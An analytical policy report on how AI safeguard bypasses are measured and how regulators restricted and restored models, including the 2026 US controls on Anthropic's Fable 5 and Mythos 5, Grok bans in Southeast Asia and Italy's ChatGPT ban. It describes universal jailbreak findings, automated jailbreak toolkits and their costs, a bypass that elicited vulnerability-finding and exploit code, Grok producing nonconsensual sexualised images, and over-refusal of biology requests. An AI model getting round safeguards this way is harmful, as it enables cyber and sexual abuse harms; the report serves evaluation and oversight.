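In tests of a later version that needed less compute, no participant found a bypass that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final design withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that it would stop people like the participants, but weaker evidence that it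 would stop experts with automated tools, because such experts had already beaten its predecessor.

### The price of a bypass

Because testers break nearly every safeguard eventually, evaluators often measure how much time or money it takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to bypass some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although testers had broken every system. A year later, American government auditors still got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*).

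FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. Its researchers split known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them. They ran several hundred thousand prompts in areas including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal attack.

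| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The ranking comes from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and the figure of $278 from the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

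GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's study, although UK AISI had broken it within hours. The results can both be right because UK AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI had also worked on the bypasses UK AISI reported by the time FAR.AI published. FAR.AI combined known techniques and estimated the cost for a low-effort attacker. It calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

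When a test measures the cost of finding a bypass, a low result is more informative than a high one. Almost anyone who wants a bypass can afford $58. A cost above $14,000 would deter many people acting alone, but probably not a criminal group expecting to steal millions. And if the first attacker publishes the bypass, others can use it without paying to find it.

### Harmless requests

A safeguard that blocks nearly every attack can still be a poor one if it also blocks a lot of ordinary work. Suppose users send a model 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the others. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests is harmful.

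Real classifiers may catch less than this. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology examples and 80.6 per cent of cybersecurity ones. A stricter setting would usually catch more, but in the invented example each rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate would block another 10,000 harmless requests.

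Better design can reduce both errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their final system would refuse 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the first generation. On 10 million requests, that is 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. The system first checks every exchange with a classifier that needs little computing power, then passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some computing time but does not block the user.

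An average refusal rate can still obscure which users a safeguard affects most. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, which hardly affected programmers but made the model nearly useless to biologists. The company retrained the classifier in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model then fell by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. People asking health questions or doing coursework benefited most. The safeguard still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not use the model for much of their work.

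False positives can also fall because a company has changed what it counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. This policy change may be sensible, but it does not make the classifier more accurate. A regulator should therefore ask for the false positive and false negative rates before and after a change, measured on the same set of requests with the same labels.

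A single score that counts both harmful answers and needless refusals stops a company from looking safe by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced such an index, which combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones and includes a test with common bypass techniques. The regulator would still need the separate rates, since a model that answers attackers' requests could get the same score as one that refuses nurses' questions.

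### When weaker models can already do it

A company may admit that a bypass works but argue that it does not matter because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic argued this about the Fable 5 bypass that led to the US restriction. The company tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for bypasses also gives a low score for capability gain when existing tools can do as much.

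A regulator should count only the harm that restoring the capability would add, and an attacker who switches from one model to an equally good one adds none. But whether two models are equally good depends on which tasks the company compares, because models that perform the same on easy tasks can differ greatly on hard ones.

Testing a model only on short tasks can hide an improvement in its abilities, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, show. Each model solved all 22 of the relatively short hacking challenges run by the security company Irregular at least once. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2.

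A regulator should test a bypass on some tasks that only the stronger model can do, because the bypass may itself make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on a model that normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49 per cent with the other. But some bypasses have little effect on capability. When nothing was blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks with the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI found and 83.6 per cent without it.

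UK AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes which tasks they can solve. Comparing models under a tight computing limit could therefore miss an advantage that a patient attacker would find.

The argument can also allow risk to rise gradually. Suppose a regulator lets each new model add 10 per cent to the harm possible with existing tools, and then counts that model among the existing tools. After eight models the harm has more than doubled, although no single decision looked reckless. The existing tools used for comparison are already becoming more capable. UK AISI reported in 2026 that recent open-weight models trailed leading closed models in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

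Comparing a model only with its competitors would also let the company with the weakest safeguards set the standard for the rest. After FAR.AI's study, any developer could have pointed out that attackers needed only $58 to get help from Grok.

Comparing a model with another available tool is most persuasive when that tool is an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it and keeping a restriction on a similar model prevents little. The comparison is much weaker when the other tool is a commercial model that the regulator could also restrict. To guard against a gradual rise in risk, a regulator could compare each new model with the tools available on a fixed date and limit the total added risk.

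### A safety case for restoring a capability

A regulator needs a way to combine these results into a decision. Engineers in other fields use a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), quoting a British defence standard, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument has a main claim and premises that together support it, so critics can see which premise to dispute.

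*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument that an imaginary AI assistant's safeguards are strong enough. The would-be attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take to evade the safeguards. The developer adds that time to the time an attack would take with an unprotected assistant, then asks experts how long would-be attackers are likely to persist.

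For example, suppose 40 novices a year begin a serious attempt at an attack, which takes ten weeks with an AI assistant that has no safeguards, and those who finish have a 5 per cent chance of success. If half of them persist for ten weeks, an average of one attack a year succeeds. If safeguards add ten weeks and only a tenth of the novices persist for all twenty, the average falls to 0.2 a year. The assistant's contribution in each case is the average minus the number of attacks a year that would succeed without any AI assistant.

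Once somebody publishes a bypass, other attackers no longer have to find their own, and the extra ten weeks disappear. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep testing after release, and improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is about to pass the limit. In their simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after the safeguards suddenly stopped working. They call the simulation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, so the three months is not a forecast.

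A much shorter case might support restoring a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities after a regulator suspended that ability because someone bypassed the model's safeguards. The main claim would be that the expected harm from public access will stay below an agreed limit.

| Premise | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The main added danger comes from attackers with modest skills and money | Expert assessment; tests of the model without safeguards | Skilled attackers may gain more than expected |
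| The reported bypass and its close variants no longer work | Repeat tests; variants the company has not seen | Testers may overlook a variant |
| Any other bypass costs more effort than these attackers will spend | Long attacks by outside experts who know the safeguards | Somebody may find a cheap bypass and share it |
| The company can detect a new bypass and cut off access before serious harm | Monitoring records; timed drills | An attack may take only hours |
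| The public will use the version that experts tested | Version records; retests after changes | The company may adjust the classifier |

The main claim depends on all five premises. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77 per cent.

The weakest premise is that any other bypass would take too many resources. It concerns attacks that nobody has tried yet, and UK AISI's results with GPT-5.6 Sol give little reason to trust it. The regulator should therefore expect that premise to fail at some point and examine closely how quickly the company can respond.

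A month might be soon enough to respond to a bypass if an attack requires many weeks of laboratory work, but someone with a working bypass might break into a poorly defended network within a day. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. For a cyber capability, the regulator should probably set the permitted response time in hours and make the company prove in a drill that it can respond that quickly.

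### What outside testers need

Testers first need to know which model they are testing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, outside evaluators often could not tell. If a classifier flagged a prompt in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who connected their own software got a refusal unless they had chosen to send blocked prompts to Opus.

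*Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts how different ways of handling blocked questions gave very different scores. Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and came second when Opus answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.56 per cent and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus, which made up roughly 8 per cent of its main index. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

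These organisations were measuring ability, but the same confusion could make a test of safeguards unreliable. A tester might take a weak answer from Opus as evidence that Fable 5 could not do the task, or report a harmful answer from Opus as a bypass of Fable 5 that never happened. A regulator needs results from the model without safeguards to estimate the harm a bypass could do, and results from the version the public will use to estimate how often bypasses succeed. Because a company can adjust its classifiers at any time, it should also have to report changes so that testers can repeat the tests.

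Testers also need to know which safeguards exist. Anthropic at first did not tell users when Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced AI models. It expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised after complaints. A tester who did not know about the safeguard could easily have mistaken its effect for a lack of ability in the model.

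For tests of its earlier classifiers, Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and live classifier scores. A few testers have to discover in weeks what thousands of people might discover over months, and inside knowledge partly makes up for the difference. Companies can still fairly object that the results exaggerate the danger, because real attackers lack such help.

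Even with that knowledge, testers need time. The participant who found the only bypass that got answers to all eight weapons questions past one of Anthropic's newer classifiers reported spending 100 hours on it, so a two-day test would almost certainly have been too short to find it. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations more than a month with GPT-5.6. Repeated rounds of testing also help because testers can attack each fix as the company makes it.

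Finally, testers need to be free to publish unwelcome results. OpenAI disclosed in its own document that UK AISI had broken the company's safeguards in every round, but the document did not specify how many universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found or how long each had taken. Testers can publish such figures, along with the version they tested and the access they had, without revealing how a bypass works. A tester whose next contract or early access depends on the company may be reluctant to do so unless, before the tests begin, the regulator guarantees the right to publish.

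## The June 2026 US controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models after outside researchers got past the safeguards on one of them. The department withdrew the restriction 18 days later. In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, government staff tested it, and the company promised to work more closely with officials.

### Release, report and order

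Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its trusted access programme for organisations that defend important software.

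Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's involvement to a call on 11 June. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was speaking to White House officials about something else when he mentioned the bypass, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

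A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

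Lutnick relied on two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm called this use of the powers novel, partly because the department had long advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

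Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) said the letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, whereas Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, said it raised a fear of foreign military use. Both descriptions may be fair, since a letter can name a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had so far given the company only verbal evidence of a bypass.

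### Was it a serious bypass and a slow response?

Administration officials thought the bypass was dangerous and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which summarized Politico's reporting. They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".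 Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

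Some outsiders sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and she thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

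Nearly everything known about the telephone calls comes from unnamed people with an interest in defending one side, but the times are better established. Both models stayed available until after the letter arrived, about four hours after the call that Anthropic described. Whether leaving them available was reckless depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and 90 minutes was very little time for the company to find out.

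### The letters that restored access

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Ten days later Lutnick sent a letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter, which did not mention any change for Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

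The government's terms are known mainly from reporters who saw the letters. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the 26 June letter. The main accounts of the last letter are *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which lists the commitments, and a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

| | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
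|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Licence needed to give either model to any foreign national | No licence needed for Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own | No licence needed for either model |
| Anthropic's commitments | None reported | Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases | Detect and address security risks; cooperate on protocols for these and future models; report malicious activity |
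| Powers Lutnick mentioned | Criminal and civil penalties | Adjust the licence requirement if circumstances change; change the list at any time | Reconsider the decision and reimpose a licence if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This order can be justified because the government knew who the users were, many of them needed the model to find flaws in their own systems, and a list of approved organisations directly addresses the worry that the model might reach a foreign intelligence service. Fable 5 was open to anybody, so its return depended much more on the classifier.

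Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The legal restrictions had been fully lifted, so nobody needed a licence for Mythos 5 any more, but the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that it was still available only to American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic had always limited access to Mythos 5 and was now "coordinating" with the government on letting other partners in. Foreign partners therefore had at best a promise of access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union had obtained an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days.

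Breaching the commitments could bring the restriction back, but they are vague. Rusal and En+ had to send OFAC monthly certificates and their board minutes, so a missing document would have been an obvious breach. It is much harder to tell whether a company has cooperated enough on protocols that do not yet exist. The promise also covers future models, which played no part in the bypass.

Anthropic announced more detailed commitments of its own. It would give government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The reports of Lutnick's letter do not make clear whether breaking one of these commitments would be grounds for reimposing the controls.

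### The evidence for the fix

Anthropic's main evidence was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The block rate comes from Anthropic alone. Even if the rate is accurate, it covers only one technique, and a determined attacker could make hundreds of attempts.

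The company also admitted that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. There is little reason to doubt this, since the admission went against its commercial interest. But the company gave no figure, so outsiders could not judge whether the extra protection justified the inconvenience to programmers.

Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do the same tasks. This supports a different argument, that the bypass had never added much danger. If Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence would have had access to this ability even without Fable 5. The government has not publicly confirmed the comparison, and Amodei did not persuade officials when he made a similar argument on 12 June.

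Even with the fix, a user who repeated Amazon's test might get much the same result, because the requests that the classifier blocks go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could also find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier is still useful if it stops people from using the technique on harder problems that only Fable 5 can solve, but Anthropic described no test of the technique on such problems, either before or after the fix.

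The strongest evidence should have come from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the only public account is Anthropic's, which gives no scores or description of the tests. If CAISI already considered the old safeguards that strong, its verdict does not show what the new classifier improved, and it is hard to see why the department needed to restrict the model. CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, or officials may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

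Lutnick did not endorse the 99 per cent figure or accept that the bypass had been minor in either of his statements, as reported. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he announced that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and withdrawn the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

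Some independent support came after the decision. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July, reported that Fable 5's safeguards had held against its automated attacks. Officials could not have relied on this result in June. The tests also covered the safeguards as a whole, so they cannot show how much the new classifier contributed.

### A scale for the severity of bypasses

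The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. On 18 June Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that they were drafting a framework to assess such flaws and guide government intervention. Anthropic worked on an early version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published it at the start of July.

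Anthropic proposes to score a bypass on four factors and add up the scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many kinds of attack it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they know it. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

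If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is at level 0, whatever the other factors. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example because no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had let a model discover the flaw then, and no other tool could have done so, the bypass would have been serious. Today the same bypass would be at level 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

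The Amazon bypass scores very differently on Anthropic's evidence than on the administration's account. Neither side has released its own rating, so the scores below are estimates based on the published descriptions.

| Factor | On Anthropic's evidence | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models did the same | High, because it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5 |
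| Breadth | Low, because it gave access to one kind of behaviour | High, for the same reason |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly high, because the prompting seems to have needed little skill | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | Low, if only Amazon had it and kept it confidential | Higher, if five other companies found a way through within days |
| Likely level | 0 | 3 or 4 |

Almost everything depends on capability gain, and therefore on the difficulty of the tasks that the assessors compare. If Amazon's researchers tried the technique only on code with fairly easy flaws, a score of zero would be weak evidence about harder flaws.

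The exploit is also harder to dismiss than the rest of the report. Anthropic says the bypass reached only its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. But Anthropic also lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code in Amazon's report seems to fall in that high-risk category. The code may have been harmless, since even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write it, but a safeguard that lets through an easy exploit might also let through a harder one.

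A company that scores bypasses of its own model has an interest in finding no capability gain. An assessor such as CAISI would be better placed to score them if it could test the model with the safeguards removed.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the draft's publication on 3 July. In late November Anthropic still called the scale an early draft on its page, and there was no public sign that the government or another developer had adopted it. Even if it had been adopted, officials would still have had to judge which level justified cutting off a model and what evidence would be enough to restore it.

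### Conditions, checks and publication

The published accounts of the 12 June letter include no conditions for lifting the controls. Officials had told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, they insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If that was ever the condition, the government must have dropped it, because Anthropic wrote on the day the controls were lifted that it expected people to find more bypasses. Like Rusal, Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what the government would accept.

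The new classifier addressed the reported bypass closely but the legal reason for the order only in part. Blocking dangerous requests to Fable 5 protects against foreign intelligence officers as well as ordinary criminals. It does nothing about Mythos 5, which never had those safeguards and was dangerous because of who might receive access. Officials had worried about that danger before Fable 5 existed. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 Mythos users that the administration had approved, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

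The list of approved organisations addressed this concern well on 26 June. Four days later Lutnick removed the licence requirement for everyone else, and neither he nor Anthropic announced a new safeguard for Mythos 5 that would explain the change. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company. Either the stated reason was not the main one, or officials trusted Anthropic to limit the model to partners they approved.

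Verification was better than one might assume from the lack of published evidence. CAISI, which is not part of Anthropic, tested both versions of the safeguards. Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass, helped review the evidence. But the order made outside checking harder because its ban on foreign nationals also covered foreign safety institutes. UK AISI, which had tested Fable 5 before its release, would have been an obvious choice to test the new classifier.

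The government has also said little about how it assessed the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to.

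An emergency order can reasonably come before a full explanation. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in Kadi's case, but held that officials must give their reasons afterwards. Anthropic probably learned the government's reasons, since the two sides spent two weeks going through the Amazon report, but the public learned much less. In an early analysis, Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Lutnick announced the end of the controls in a post on X, and most of the technical detail came from Anthropic itself.

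### Why the government lifted the controls

Reporters could not establish what had persuaded officials. Axios wrote after the 26 June letter that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. On 30 June, Fox Business could not tell which changes or assurances had led to the withdrawal.

Officials may have lifted the controls because the new classifier reduced the danger enough, or because they had concluded, without wanting to admit it, that the bypass was minor all along. The published evidence fits the second explanation somewhat better. The comparison with weaker models supports the view that the restriction was unnecessary, and a block rate for one technique would be weak evidence of safety if the bypass had exposed everything Mythos 5 could do. Fable 5.1, a later version, lets users search for software vulnerabilities, which is much of what the Amazon researchers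 had got Fable 5 to do.

Some critics saw a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Chatham House called the controls "just the latest chapter" in that dispute and part of a shift towards ad hoc government control. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government had removed the models "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A person familiar with the events saw the start of a de facto licensing system and told Axios that companies would no longer "screw with the White House".

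The commitments give this view some support, because a promise to cooperate on future models would not fix a bypass in Fable 5. But the first warning came from one of Anthropic's biggest investors, which had little to gain from hurting it. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, so Anthropic was not its only target. Officials told Axios they had singled out Mythos because no other model was yet as capable. Distrust left over from the Pentagon dispute could have made officials act sooner, even if it was not their reason for acting.

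Anthropic had strong reasons to settle, whatever the motive was. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that the government would turn the models off again, could obstruct the sale. Anthropic's promises are therefore weak evidence that it accepted the government's view of the bypass.

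## Chatbots and driverless cars allowed back by other authorities

An authority that lets an AI product return may have accepted the company's promise, inspected the change the company made, or measured whether the change worked. For example, a company can promise an age check to keep children off its chatbot, and an official can open the app to see that the check exists. Only a test with children or a count of underage accounts would show whether it keeps them out. The US government had some of all three kinds of evidence when it lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, but it published no measurements.

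### Grok in Southeast Asia

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would alter photographs of real women and children to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed within a day. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. According to *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), Malaysia acted partly because X's safeguards relied mostly on users reporting images after the damage was done. All three governments indicated that they would restore access only after the companies showed that they complied with local law and had adopted stronger preventive measures.

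By then X had limited some of Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok's account on X from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes.

The Philippines lifted its ban on Grok on 21 January, about five days after imposing it. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," an official at the government's cybercrime centre said, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Officials described the harm Grok had caused in some detail, but did not explain how they had tested the new safeguards.

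Malaysia's regulator met representatives of X on 21 January and restored access within days, "following confirmation" that the platform had added safety measures. It did not say who had confirmed this. It promised to keep watching and to enforce Malaysian law if X broke it.

Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February, after 22 days, and was the most open about relying on a promise from X. The company had submitted a written commitment listing stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and an incident response procedure, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Alexander Sabar, the responsible official, called the commitment "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" in Marketing-Interactive's *Grok returns to Indonesia after brief regulatory pause*. He said the authorities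 would verify and test these steps and could suspend Grok again, according to Republic World's *Indonesia Lets Elon Musk’s Grok Back Online Under Tight Supervision* (2026).

Testing safeguards after lifting a restriction is defensible when the regulator can quickly reimpose it, and a country that has blocked a website once can block it again in hours. But nobody can recall a fake nude photograph once people have shared it. If the promised safeguards didn't work, the people in the pictures would be harmed before the regulator found out.

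Reuters ran the best public test. In mid-January, its reporters in the United States and Britain asked the Grok chatbot to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent). In late January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access, it complied with 29 of 43 (67 per cent). With samples this small, chance could explain the difference. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images, so the change X announced had taken effect there, but the chatbot still behaved much as before.

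These results do not show what a user in Manila or Jakarta would have received, because X had said it would block some requests only where they were illegal. Officials there could have run the same test in an afternoon. None of the three governments appears to have published such results, including those from the tests Indonesia promised.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models, did not tell people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy.

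On 11 April the Garante issued a list of measures with a deadline for each. The list resembled an FDA hold letter much more than anything Grok's owners received. OpenAI carried out enough of the measures to restore ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

| Before the return | Left for later |
|---|---|
| A privacy notice explaining how OpenAI uses data for training | A publicity campaign to tell Italians about that use |
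| A form for objecting to the use of one's data, open to people who do not use ChatGPT | A plan for real age verification, due by 31 May |
| A way to have inaccurate personal data deleted | A working age verification system, due by 30 September |
| A page asking returning users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent | The Garante's investigation of whether OpenAI had broken the law |

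The Garante could decide quickly because it could inspect everything in the first column by visiting the website. But the inspection could establish only that the forms and notices existed, and any 11-year-old could still click the age-confirmation button. OpenAI also told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements that ChatGPT made about people, so it offered to delete them instead. The Garante accepted this. The only alternative was probably to keep the service closed until researchers found a way to correct such statements.

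The investigation continued after the service returned and lasted until the end of 2024. The Garante then fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not reported the March 2023 leak to it, and had lacked proper age checks. It also faulted OpenAI over the publicity campaign, one of the requirements left until after the service returned. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

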